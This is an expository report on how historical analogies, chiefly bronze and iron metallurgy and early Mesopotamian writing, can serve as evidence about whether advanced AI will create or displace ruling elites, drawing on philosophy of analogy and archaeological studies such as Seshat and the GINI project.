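# Historical analogies as evidence about the effects of advanced AI

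## What does it mean to use history as evidence about AI?

In forecasting, a historical analogy uses what an older technology did to predict what a newer one will do. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with steam power, electricity, the printing press and writing. Many of these comparisons are about who gained power and who lost it when a technology spread. They matter most for advanced AI, meaning AI systems able to do most of the cognitive work that people are now paid for, whether or not such systems exist yet.

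A typical argument is that the people who controlled metal became rulers, and so did the people who controlled writing, so the people who control advanced AI will become rulers too. The conclusion may well be true, but the premises support it only if those earlier people really did become rulers, metal or writing was the reason they did, and AI shares whatever property of metal and writing brought them to power.

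### The parts of an argument by analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out philosophers' standard form for arguments of this kind. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something similar. In the argument about rulers, the source is the past episode, such as the spread of metal, and the target is advanced AI. The further feature, which the forecaster projects onto AI, is rule by whoever controls the technology.

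In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out such arguments in two columns. Someone who accepts the argument from metal might fill them in as follows.

| | Metal (source case) | Advanced AI (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Ore is scarce and few people can smelt it | Few companies own enough computing power to train the strongest systems |
| Shared feature | Fighters with metal weapons beat fighters without them | Organisations with AI outcompete organisations without it |
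| Projected feature | The people who control metal become rulers | The people who control AI become rulers |

Hesse called the resemblances across each row horizontal relations and the connections down each column vertical relations. She gave much of the weight to vertical relations, whereas popular writing about AI mostly lists resemblances. Under her causal condition, the scarcity of ore has to be part of the reason that the people who controlled it came to rule, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that scarce computing power could work in the same way. If chiefs instead ruled first and then used their wealth to buy up the bronze, both shared features could still be real, but a forecaster would have no grounds for expecting AI companies to rule anybody. If anything, the case would suggest that existing rulers will buy up AI.

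Resemblances alone are a poor guide, even when they are all real. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He was right about the orbits and the moons, but these features are not enough to make a planet habitable. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless it is known to be irrelevant, so applying his rule depends mostly on knowing which resemblances are irrelevant. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has produced an acceptable general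 rule for valid inference by analogy. Judging the comparison between AI and metal therefore requires knowing something about both, not just counting their resemblances.

Hesse also asked that the source and the target not differ in anything essential. Physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction with the help of an analogy to flowing fluid. When they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable in Hesse's view, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. The argument from metal may face a difference of the same sort. A bronze sword is in one person's hand or another's, while anyone who obtains the files of a trained AI model can copy them. If scarcity explains why metal made rulers, easy copying could break the argument. (Or it might not, since running the copies still takes a great deal of computing power.)

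The philosopher Paul Bartha gives a general method for judging analogies in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009). He holds that a good analogical argument has to spell out a clear relationship in the source, the case being reasoned from, and that this relationship must be one that could also hold more generally. In his simplest example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the guess, Bartha would write out the proof for rectangles, note which assumptions it uses, and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions; other resemblances between rectangles and boxes don't matter.

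A forecaster has no proof but can write out a causal story in the same way. For metal, the story might be that ore and skill are scarce, so a small group can keep weapons from everybody else. The armed group can then take part of each harvest by force, and the arrangement lasts because the farmers have nowhere else to go. A critic can challenge each step. For example, the last step would fail if the farmers could leave. In the corresponding story about AI, the first step would fail if a rival company had an equally good model.

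Writing out the story also shows whether a difference between two cases weakens or strengthens the argument. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Christopher McKay argued by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so ancient Mars resembles Antarctica less than present-day Mars does. Yet ancient Mars is the better candidate, because cold makes life less likely. A difference may also strengthen the argument about rulers. An ancient king needed soldiers and farmers, who could desert or rebel. If advanced AI did the work of both, the AI case would differ enormously from the ancient one, and the difference would make it easier for a few people to rule. So a long list of differences between AI and bronze does not by itself weaken the argument.

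### Possibilities, base rates and mechanisms

People who bring history into debates about AI use it to do several jobs, and they often switch between them without notice.

The easiest use of an analogy is to suggest a possibility. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. He had no causal account of why something with those twelve properties would also have this one. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also kill pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. In both cases the analogy supplied a hypothesis and an experiment settled it. Nobody can run such an experiment on advanced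 AI ahead of time, so a possibility drawn from history remains only a possibility until there is other evidence.

A second use of history is to supply a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes this kind of argument, though without an explicit count. It argues that the great technological advances of the last two hundred years did not cause widespread job losses or social instability, and that we should not expect AI to cause them either because it is an advance of the same sort. ITIF acknowledges that the record becomes "much less reassuring" if AI really is a technology like none before. Base rates are attractive because they require no theory of why things happened. But they do require a defensible choice of which cases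 belong in the class, and enough independent cases to count, which is a hard statistical problem with so few episodes.

The remaining use of history is to support a mechanism, meaning the causal steps by which a technology changes who holds power. The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery after seeing what power looms did in the cotton industry. In 1821 he wrote that the same cause could raise a country's net revenue and make part of its population redundant. Knowable Magazine reports that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw lessons from his reversal for AI and wages. Ricardo described how machinery can benefit owners while hurting workers, and an economist can ask whether the conditions for that hold in an office full of AI systems. One well-documented case can therefore support a mechanism, though it can't provide a useful base rate for how often machines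 hurt workers. A researcher who uses a case this way has to show the causal steps both in the past and for AI. The past steps can be very difficult to establish for societies that left no written records.

Only base rates and mechanisms are evidence for a prediction. An analogy that shows only that something is possible makes it worth investigating but leaves its likelihood open. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because learning that something is possible can slightly raise its probability. Darwin thought that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and someone who had never considered that AI might create a ruling class should perhaps raise their estimate a little on hearing about bronze. But that small increase falls far short of justifying the claim that whoever controls AI *will* rule. Kenny Easwaran, in his review of *By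 Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically use analogies in domains they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, and for now advanced AI is such a domain. Where direct evidence about AI systems exists, it should usually count for more than historical analogies.

### Elites, and two ways they can change

This report scores cases by elite formation and elite displacement because "power" is too vague a term. An elite is a small group with lasting, disproportionate control over wealth, force, offices or authoritative knowledge. Elite formation is the rise of a group that did not previously have such control. Elite displacement is the loss of such control by a group that had it, regardless of who gains it.

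Elite formation and displacement can happen together or separately. Suppose traders bring bronze to a valley governed by one family. If the family buys all the bronze and keeps governing, it has better weapons, but no elite has formed or been displaced. If the traders become a second power alongside the family, a new elite has formed without displacing the old one. If the traders drive the family out, both have happened. If weapons become so cheap that every farmer owns one, the family may lose power without anyone replacing it, which is displacement without formation.

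The claim that the people who controlled metal became rulers doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. A rich grave full of bronze shows that somebody important had metal, but not whether that person's family was important before the metal came. Only a rise from outside the old elite would count as formation.

AI could lead to the same outcomes. Governments and large firms might adopt it and keep the power they already have. The heads of AI companies might gain lasting control over systems that governments depend on, while the governments keep their own powers. Cheap AI advice might end doctors' and lawyers' control of specialised knowledge and spread the benefit across millions of patients and clients. A person worried about one of these outcomes has little reason to worry about another, and people with different worries would want different laws.

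Combining the two would also make any base rate misleading. A forecaster who counts "technologies that changed who held power" adds cases where a new group rose to cases where an old group fell, and can't use the total to predict either outcome. The definitions also exclude some important changes. A weaver who loses his living to a power loom suffers a serious loss, but he was never part of an elite. A merchant who gets rich for ten years and then goes bankrupt doesn't count as forming a new elite.

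### What follows from a technology and what depends on people

Even a correctly scored case doesn't show how much of the outcome the technology caused. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), three researchers at Google, propose a way to work this out in *AI is (not) the new*. They object to "gestalt analogies", which convey how big a change is without identifying the property the comparison depends on. Someone who calls AI the new printing press may mean that it spreads text widely, that it undermines established authorities on knowledge, or that it changes culture fast. Each meaning leads to a different historical lesson.

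They ask the person making the comparison to specify three things. The site is the particular human activity in which the technology intervenes. The telegraph sped up the delivery of news, but in commodity markets it reorganised trading and helped to create modern financial speculation, so "the effect of the telegraph" is not one thing. The governing logic is the principle on which the technology works at that site. A library catalogue and a search engine share a logic, since both point the reader to a source. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, composes an answer from statistical patterns in its training text. The technical mechanism is the physical or computational process that carries out the logic: cards in a drawer for the catalogue, prediction of the next fragment of text for the language model. (This is narrower than a mechanism in the sense of the previous pages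 of argument about Ricardo, which includes the social steps leading from a technology to a change in power.)

Qadri and colleagues distinguish structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. A structural consequence of printing was that thousands of identical copies of a text could be produced without the errors that crept in when scribes copied by hand. The split in the Catholic Church was a contingent consequence, because it depended not only on printing but also on movements to translate scripture into everyday languages and on political protection from local princes.

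They class the loss of provenance in language models as structural. The model blends its sources before it produces a word, so the reader cannot trace an answer to its origin as one traces a catalogue card to a book. They think systems that retrieve documents before writing from them reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the reader still sees a rewritten version of the source. They admit that the line between structural and contingent is open to dispute. The opacity of AI systems might be an unavoidable result of statistical training on a huge scale, or it might result from decisions not to publish training data or invest in research on how models work inside.

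The framework is about culture and knowledge, and its inventors don't test it against forecasts whose outcomes are known. It is still useful for questions about elites, though somewhat discouraging for forecasters. In the inventors' own example, the effect of printing on an established elite counts as contingent. A forecaster in the 1450s who understood the press perfectly could not have deduced the Reformation from it. If most changes of elite are like that, a forecaster arguing from printing to AI has to compare the surrounding institutions as well as the technologies.

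I would not go so far as to treat contingent outcomes as unpredictable, though. -

A technology can make an outcome much more likely without making it certain, and the two-way division leaves out such tendencies. For example, cheap identical copies presumably helped the translators. A base rate measures these tendencies when there are enough cases to compute one.

### Choosing the source case

Much of the disagreement about AI and history comes from writers starting with different historical episodes, and a writer's choice of episode is often enough to guess the forecast. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, starts from steam, electricity and information technology, which are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. He concludes that AI's full economic effects will take time and will depend on organisation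 and policy. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) starts from language instead and argues that AI's effects could come quickly, because AI spreads over existing digital networks, whereas steam and electricity took decades to spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with a wider range of events, including the invention of writing around 3200 BCE.

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) bases the choice of analogy on what AI turns out to do. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the digital computer, he expects broad economic, military and political change, which various frictions will make gradual and uneven. If AI replaces human labour in most domains, the closest analogues are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Advanced AI as defined above comes close to replacing labour on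 that scale. Two episodes are too few to give much of a base rate, so an argument from them has to rest on causal mechanisms.

*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a more ambitious proposal. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology with strategic value to states, and its central claim is that the development of such technologies follows a distinct political pattern. Its model gives the state, firms and researchers their own goals, resources and constraints, and follows them through a technology's life cycle. This is at least the right kind of claim, because a critic can check whether the actors in AI have the goals and constraints that the model assigns to them.

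The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, grants that each technology levels off, but sees history as a succession of technologies, each building on the last, in which overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who doubts that reading of history can look at the same computer chips and expect a plateau. Fisher and Severini are surely right about part of the dispute. But Garfinkel's condition, whether AI can take over most human labour, is partly a technical question, and studying past technologies won't answer it.

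### Lessons for regulation

Some people study past technologies to learn how to regulate AI, which is a different task from predicting its effects. A writer for the think tank Brookings argues that most inventions did both good and harm, and that the policy response was crucial in limiting the harm. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds none of them a perfect analogue. He can give advice without forecasting what AI will be like, because his advice is conditional. An international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and has physical parts that inspectors can monitor. A model like the Internet's may do if the risks are minimal.

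Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how each was governed, and because the four differ from one another. That is a sensible way to collect lessons, but technologies chosen for fame and variety would make a bad reference class.

Regulation also changes the record that forecasters later use. President Kennedy predicted that by the 1970s fifteen to twenty-five nations might have nuclear weapons. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave up its arsenal. Treaties and inspections probably account for some of the gap, so a forecaster who attributes the low number to the technology alone will misread the case.

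## Did metal tools and weapons create ruling classes?

The best-known argument that metal was a source of power comes from V. Gordon Childe, an Australian archaeologist who wrote popular histories of the ancient world in the 1930s and 1940s. Bronze is an alloy of copper and tin, and tin is rare. Childe reasoned that bronze weapons therefore depended on long-distance trade and belonged mostly to whoever could organise and pay for it. Iron ore is common, so many more people had metal tools and weapons once iron came into use.

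### Childe's argument

Childe (1930) argued in *The Bronze Age* that a village that wanted bronze had to give up its self-sufficiency and rely on outside supplies. Any farmer could make a flint knife or grind a stone axe-head in his spare time, but smelting and casting took a long apprenticeship and full-time work, so other people had to grow the smith's food. The smith also needed ore from elsewhere, because copper lay mostly in mountains and the early civilisations grew up in river valleys that had none. Tin was harder to get, and the two metals occurred near each other only in the Caucasus, Bohemia, Spain and Cornwall.

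In *What Happened in History* (1942), Childe argued that feeding the miners, smiths and carriers who supplied metal took a large surplus of food, and he doubted that better tools alone would have persuaded peasants to produce it. War gave people a stronger reason, because a flint dagger might snap in a fight. In southern Mesopotamia, where stone also had to be imported, metal may have been cheaper because it lasted longer. Once states existed, they usually kept a monopoly on the metal trade, and their bronze-armed soldiers seemed invincible to poorer neighbours.

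In Childe's account, iron ended this advantage. Ancient furnaces could not melt iron, so smiths had to hammer the slag out of a spongy lump, and the kings who first had a good method kept it secret. Foreign mercenaries in the Hittite army, in what is now Turkey, eventually learned the method and passed it on. A shekel of silver bought 40 shekels of iron in Asia Minor in the eighteenth century BCE and 225 a thousand years later. Peasants could now afford an iron axe to clear land, artisans could own their tools without depending on a palace or temple, and a commoner could fight a bronze-armed knight on more equal terms.

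Childe believed that societies already had masters and servants before bronze strengthened the masters, so the popular claim that metal created rulers goes further than he did. He thought that farming peoples in Syria had conquered one another before there were any cities, and that the conquerors kept some of the defeated as serfs or slaves. He also thought that a chief could make his authority hereditary through wealth in cattle or servants, and that the members of secret societies who monopolised rituals could develop into a priesthood. Apart from trinkets, weapons were the first metal objects that people regularly put in graves, but by his account this became common only after the first cities had created an economy that could pay for metal.

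### What the argument predicts

Nobody can dig up power itself, but both halves of the argument have consequences for things that archaeologists can find.

| | If scarce bronze made rulers | If common iron weakened them |
|---|---|---|
| Graves | Rich graves appear after bronze arrives, especially along metal routes | Weapons appear in ordinary people's graves |
| Houses | The gap between large and small houses widens | The gap narrows |
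| Armies | A well-armed minority dominates | Commoners fight with good weapons, and bronze-armed elites lose their advantage |

Families that were already powerful could also acquire bronze, so the timing of rich graves matters more than the metal in them. If Childe is right, differences in rank should appear, or at least grow sharply, after the metal arrives.

The argument is also much weaker for tools than for weapons. Childe himself noted that Egyptian farmers kept using flint tools for nearly two thousand years after metal became reasonably common. If farmers could manage without metal tools, nobody could rule them by withholding those tools.

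### Rank before bronze and without it

Some of the richest prehistoric graves are older than bronze. The cemetery at Varna, on the Black Sea coast of Bulgaria, dates from around 4500 BCE. Archaeologists have excavated about 300 graves there, and a few of them contained most of the gold. One man was buried with roughly 1.5 kilograms of it.

The people of Varna also buried copper axes, so the site is not a case of inequality without metal. But gold is too soft for weapons, so wearing it gave a man no advantage in a fight. The gold looks like a sign of rank, whatever the rank was based on. One grave can't show whether the man's children inherited his position, so it is also unclear whether he belonged to an elite with *lasting* control. Some of the richest graves at Varna contain no body, so the people who filled them were staging some kind of ceremony. *100 generations of wealth equality after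 the Neolithic transitions*, a study of early farming societies, warns that mourners sometimes used grave goods to display a supposed inequality.

In the Americas, large cities and royal dynasties arose among people who relied on stone tools and weapons. Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants and enormous pyramids, and its people cut with obsidian, a volcanic glass. The kings of the Classic Maya recorded their dynasties and wars on stone monuments, and their subjects farmed and fought with stone. Much later, the Aztec capital of Tenochtitlan had between 150,000 and 300,000 people. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) describes it as at least comparable in size to Naples, the largest city of the Habsburg Empire that conquered it. Aztec soldiers fought with bows, spears and swords edged with stone blades.

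A society can have kings, cities and armies without metal tools or weapons, so ruling classes don't require metal. Metal may still have helped to create ruling classes in Europe and Asia, where many societies had it.

### Were houses more unequal after bronze?

Graves record a single event, so archaeologists increasingly compare houses instead. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* describes how the GINI project, an international effort, measures inequality in ancient settlements. The researchers use the floor areas of a settlement's homes to calculate a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the homes are the same size and approaches 1 as a few take up nearly all the space. Another paper from the project, *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, reports that variation in house size in preindustrial societies is proportional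 to income inequality and tends to understate wealth inequality.

Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist and one of the leaders of the project, had already published an influential comparison of this kind with colleagues in *Nature* in 2017, using 63 sites or groups of sites, mostly in Eurasia, North America and Mesoamerica. The median Gini was 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale cultivators and 0.35 for larger farming societies. After the Neolithic, the period in which people took up farming, inequality rose further in Eurasia than in the Americas. Kohler and his colleagues attributed the difference to large domestic animals. A household with oxen could plough much more land than one with hoes, and so could grow richer than its neighbours. Horses later carried mounted warriors who could conquer and hold larger territories.

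That explanation doesn't depend on bronze, but the comparison doesn't rule out bronze as a cause. Eurasia had oxen as well as metal tools and weapons, while the societies of North America and Mesoamerica had very little of any of them. Separating the effects of animals from those of metal would require evidence from places that had one without the other.

In the project's main paper, published in 2025, Kohler and colleagues covered over 47,000 homes at more than 1,100 sites. They found that lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops. Inequality went together with land becoming scarcer than labour and with some settlements growing much larger than their neighbours. Scarce land could create an elite without metal, because a family with good fields can pass them to its children while other families have no free land to move to.

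The project also found that changes in productivity predicted inequality poorly, so even if bronze made farms and workshops more productive, inequality would not necessarily have risen. War sometimes reduced inequality, so better weapons need not have raised it either.

*Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* offers evidence on the effect of bronze itself by tracking inequality over time in one region, the plains of what is now Hungary and the surrounding lands. The average Gini was 0.210 in the earlier prehistoric sites and 0.202 in the later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inequality seemed to rise during the Bronze Age, but the trend was not statistically significant (P = 0.106). The most unequal settlements, with Ginis of about 0.6, were two small sites from the Copper Age, before bronze.

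If bronze had created a rich ruling class in these settlements, the later figure should be higher. But the study has few data from between 3800 and about 2000 BCE, when bronze arrived in the region, and its sample is so small that it could miss a moderate rise. The study is evidence against a large, lasting effect on houses, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

House sizes can also fail to reveal a ruling class. If a lord lives in a fortified hall and takes grain from ten villages of identical huts, each village will have a Gini near zero. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* makes the general point that measured inequality depends on which homes the researcher groups together, and it compares settlements as well as the homes within them. *Assessing Classic Maya multi-scalar household inequality in southern Belize* takes a similar approach within one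 small region.

In some societies, powerful people may not have built large houses. *But some were more equal than others*, a study of the Neolithic town of Çatalhöyük in Turkey, left building size out of its comparison because size seemed to have little connection to social position there. Childe described the Aunjetitz people of Bronze Age central Europe as controlling the exploitation of ore and the trade in metal and amber, but most of them lived in round pits dug into the soil.

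### Taxing the metal trade

*The Dawn of Civilization*, a paper by the economists Flückiger, Larch and colleagues (2024), revives Childe's argument in a form that depends less on weapons. It proposes that bronze created new elites at places where traders had to pass. A trader carrying tin through a mountain valley can't easily go around it, so whoever holds the valley can charge a toll. The elite also protects the traders from bandits, which leaves both sides better off than if robbery were unrestrained.

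To test this, they divided Europe, Asia and Africa into a grid, calculated the cheapest routes from copper and tin mines to farmland, and counted how many routes crossed each square. Nearly all the known cities with at least 10,000 people before 1300 BCE were in squares that many routes crossed. The causation could run the other way, since cities encourage people to open mines and clear fields. So they repeated the calculation with natural ore deposits, whether or not anyone had mined them, and with an estimate of how much plant growth the ancient climate could support. Doubling the number of routes through a square still raised the chance of a city there by more than half the average chance.

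The dates are the most persuasive evidence. Early bronze was often copper mixed with arsenic, and tin replaced the arsenic during the third millennium BCE. Flückiger and colleagues found that copper routes predicted cities from the fourth millennium, but that tin routes did so only from the later third millennium. If these places had merely been convenient for trade in general, it is hard to see why tin routes started to matter just when smiths began to need tin.

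They also estimated the toll each place could have charged by calculating how much transport costs would rise if traders had to avoid it. When they included both this potential toll and the number of routes in the analysis, only the toll consistently predicted cities and other signs of hierarchy. Assur, in northern Mesopotamia, fits this idea. It was a small settlement on poor land until it became a stop on the route that carried tin to Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and by about 2000 BCE it was the capital of a trading civilisation. At the other end of the route, Anatolian kings grew powerful by protecting caravans and charging them tolls. If their families had not held power before, these kings are an example of elite formation.

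Metal weapons in graves are weaker evidence of elites than they seem, because people living on a metal route had more metal to bury even if their chiefs were no more powerful than chiefs elsewhere. The economists treat these weapons as a sign of elites, and found that areas of Bronze Age Europe with twice as many routes were three times as likely to have them in graves. The same problem affects an older suggestion, which *The Significance of Bronze* repeats, that the rich "Wessex" graves of southern England owed their wealth to control of Cornish tin.

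Flückiger and colleagues estimate, very crudely by their own account, that the metal trade accounts for about a third of the increase in sites with signs of complex hierarchy. They accept that chiefs and long-distance exchange existed before bronze, but claim that bronze changed the scale of both and allowed a new kind of elite to live off passing trade. This claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that metal created ruling classes.

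### The Seshat study

The largest statistical test of why societies grew in size and complexity is the 2022 study by Turchin and colleagues. It uses Seshat, a databank of features of past societies, such as whether a state had professional judges or its soldiers wore helmets. The study covers 373 societies in 35 areas between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Seshat's designers chose the areas from ten world regions so that each region includes places where complex societies arose early, late and in between.

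The researchers measured three outcomes. Scale combines a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in its army, its administration and its settlements. Governance counts eleven features of specialised government, such as full-time bureaucrats, courts and a written legal code.

The researchers then tested 17 possible causes from rival theories. In some theories, states arose to provide useful things, such as irrigation or safe markets. In others, the cause was conflict between classes, storable grain that rulers could seize, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, or war between societies. The researchers tried all of the more than 100,000 combinations of these causes, using conditions in one century to predict outcomes in the next. In each prediction, they also accounted for the society's past scale or complexity,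 since large states tend to stay large.

Theories based on agriculture and war did best. More productive farming and a longer history of farming both predicted larger and more complex societies. So did a broader range of military technology, though its effect on scale was not statistically significant. A variable for the spread of iron and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor of all three outcomes. Models based on agriculture and public services fitted much worse, by 23 to 63 points on the standard measure, where a gap of 10 leaves the weaker model with essentially no support. Romain Wacziarg, one of the researchers, says in UCLA Anderson Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations* that agriculture's importance was already well understood and that the strength of the military result was surprising.

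For scale, the best model gives this equation, where each step is a century:

Next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × farm yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry + random error

Scale is logarithmic, so a value of 6 corresponds to about a million people and a value of 5 to about 100,000. The iron and cavalry variable is 0 for a society with neither and 2 for a society with both. Gaining both therefore adds 0.32 to scale in the first century, roughly doubling the population. The squared term slows growth as a society gets bigger, until its size levels off. With a yield of one tonne per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, the predicted size levels off at tens of thousands of people without iron and cavalry and at about a million with them. The published coefficients are rounded, so these sizes are approximate, but the effect is clearly large.

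*Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study based on Seshat, found little sign that large states simply invent better weapons. A state's population, territory and quality of government were not major predictors of its military technology, whereas iron-working, horse riding and contact with other regions were. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, and the large agrarian empires copied it.

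### Size is not the same as rule

None of the three outcomes in the 2022 study records who ruled, so the study can't show how often iron or cavalry formed or displaced an elite. An empire can double in size under the same family, and outsiders can seize a kingdom without changing its borders or adding a rank to its army. The researchers did include a measure of social classes, taken from a separate set of archaeological data, but they used it as a possible cause of complexity. It appeared in only one of the three best models, and its effect was not statistically significant.

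The result is also only partly about metal, because iron and cavalry spread so closely together that the researchers could not separate their effects. Their limited evidence on the question suggests that cavalry mattered more. Very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry in each major part of Eurasia, whereas the delay after iron varied much more. In North America, the Comanche dominated the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century using horses, which the Spanish had introduced. Someone who cites the study as proof that iron weapons built empires may be attributing the effects of cavalry to iron.

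In 2021 *Nature* retracted an earlier Seshat paper, by several of the same researchers, on the origins of moralising gods. Bret Beheim and colleagues had shown that its conclusion depended on treating missing data as proof of absence. The 2022 study fills most gaps with several plausible values and repeats the analysis, but it still counts a weapon as absent unless there is evidence that a society used it. Large, literate states leave more evidence, so this rule could overstate how well armed they were relative to small societies.

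Turchin and colleagues call their results tentative and say that their method cannot establish causation for certain. They note that a cause they didn't measure might be closely correlated with one they did, and they want much better coverage of Africa and the Americas. Neighbouring societies also borrow from each other, so the 373 societies provide far fewer than 373 independent observations. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, but six of them used Seshat, so there are few independent checks.

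### Did iron level society?

Childe expected cheap iron to help commoners and poor outsiders against established elites. The Seshat results show larger states with more ranks after iron and cavalry spread, which at first looks like the opposite of what he expected.

Both could be true. If every farmer can carry a decent spear, a king can raise a much larger army, which takes more officers and officials to run. Commoners then count for more in battle without gaining any say in government. Childe himself described the early Iron Age as a time when military empires in Asia grew and consolidated.

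Childe had better grounds for claiming that iron displaced an elite in Greece, but the dates fit badly. The Mycenaean warrior nobles, who fought with bronze rapiers and chariots, disappeared around 1200 BCE, and cheap iron swords replaced their costly weapons. Turchin and colleagues put the introduction of iron and cavalry in Eurasia at around 1000 BCE, some two centuries after the collapse. Childe also thought that Mycenaean society had been getting poorer for generations and that the invaders only completed its decline. Iron probably did not bring down the old nobility, though it may have made it harder for a new bronze-armed one to form.

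### Cause, amplifier or marker

The evidence best supports the view that metal amplified the power of people who already had some. Hawaii shows how this can work, in a case recent enough to have written records. When Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, several chiefdoms controlled the islands. Kamehameha, the ruler of one of them, obtained Western weapons and used them to conquer the rest. The weapons made him much more powerful, but he was a chief before he had them. A forecaster who looked only at the result might wrongly conclude that technology had created a new ruler.

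In other cases metal only marked rank. The gold at Varna shows that some people could command rare and beautiful things, but it doesn't show that others deferred to them because of the gold.

The claim that metal created ruling classes holds up in one fairly specific case, where a necessary material came from far away and had to pass through a place that someone could hold. A new group could grow rich and powerful by controlling that place, as the Anatolian kings plausibly did. The hardness and sharpness of bronze helped create the demand, but these rulers owed their position to their control of the route. An argument from metal to AI therefore has to identify something that AI companies or governments could control in the same way. Whether AI is scarce like tin or common like iron is a separate question from how powerful it is.

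## Did writing create a ruling class or serve an existing one?

Writing appeared first in Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq, in about 3300 BCE. People there wrote on clay tablets, mostly to keep track of the grain, animals and workers of the city's large institutions. As with bronze, the heads of those institutions may already have been in power, rather than gaining it through writing.

### Uruk before the tablets

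*Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) describes how writing developed gradually from an older way of counting goods. People in Mesopotamia, the region around the Tigris and Euphrates rivers, had long used tokens, small pieces of clay that each stood for a quantity of goods. Shortly before 3300 BCE, officials began to enclose sets of tokens in hollow clay balls and roll a carved cylinder seal over the outside, so that nobody could change the count without breaking the ball. Because the ball hid the tokens, officials sometimes pressed them into its surface first to leave marks that showed the count. The tokens inside then added little, and officials moved on to flat tablets that had the marks and the seal but no tokens. Some tablets also had a sign for the kind of goods.

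With proto-cuneiform, the script that followed, a scribe could list people and goods and combine many transactions in one document. Between 3,000 and 5,000 of the earliest texts survive. Specialists usually class about 85 per cent of them as administrative, and nearly all the rest are lists of words that trainee scribes copied. One of these lists gives official titles, apparently in order of rank, so Uruk seems to have had many grades of official almost as soon as it had writing.

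Powerful people appeared well before writing. Between 4200 and 3900 BCE, buildings and graves in the region already show large differences in wealth, and some families passed on their rank. At Susa, in south-western Iran, workers raised a platform 20 metres high, using about 55,000 cubic metres of brick. Leaders in northern Mesopotamia used seals to control food stores and craftsmen. In the south, religious leaders gained control of food distribution and some crafts, and Benati and colleagues place the invention of writing after these leaders' rise.

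Writing therefore didn't form the elite that ran Uruk's temples, though it probably changed how the elite ran them. The temples became bureaucracies that employed unrelated people as scribes, priests and full-time administrators. Robert Englund, a specialist in the early tablets, thought the farming behind the later Uruk accounts must have been ten times as large as the farming behind the first.

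### Working through a ration account

A simple invented example shows what the temples gained. Suppose a storekeeper receives 2,400 litres of barley and feeds three gangs of workers for 30 days. Each worker gets 0.8 litres a day, about what one of the crude, mass-produced bowls that litter Uruk would hold. (Many archaeologists think that these were ration bowls.)

| Entry | Workers | Barley (litres) |
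|---|---|---|
| First gang | 40 | 960 |
| Second gang | 25 | 600 |
| Third gang | 15 | 360 |
| Total issued | 80 | 1,920 |
| Left in the store | | 480 |

If the store holds only 420 litres instead of the expected 480, somebody has lost or stolen 75 daily rations. An official who has never visited the store can discover this from the tablet. He can also catch a foreman who claims rations for 30 workers when last month's tablet lists 25. And he can plan, because 480 litres would feed 20 more workers for a month.

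A storekeeper with a good memory could manage three work gangs without a tablet, but his superior would have to take his word for the figures, and they would be lost if he died. Tokens sealed in clay balls solve part of the problem by preserving the count for each delivery, but adding up a hundred deliveries requires breaking every ball.

Accounts soon became too large for anyone to memorise. One early tablet records roughly 135,000 litres of barley over 37 months. It bears signs that scholars usually read as "Kushim", the name or title of an official. The barley was probably for brewing, but as rations it would have fed about 150 people over that time.

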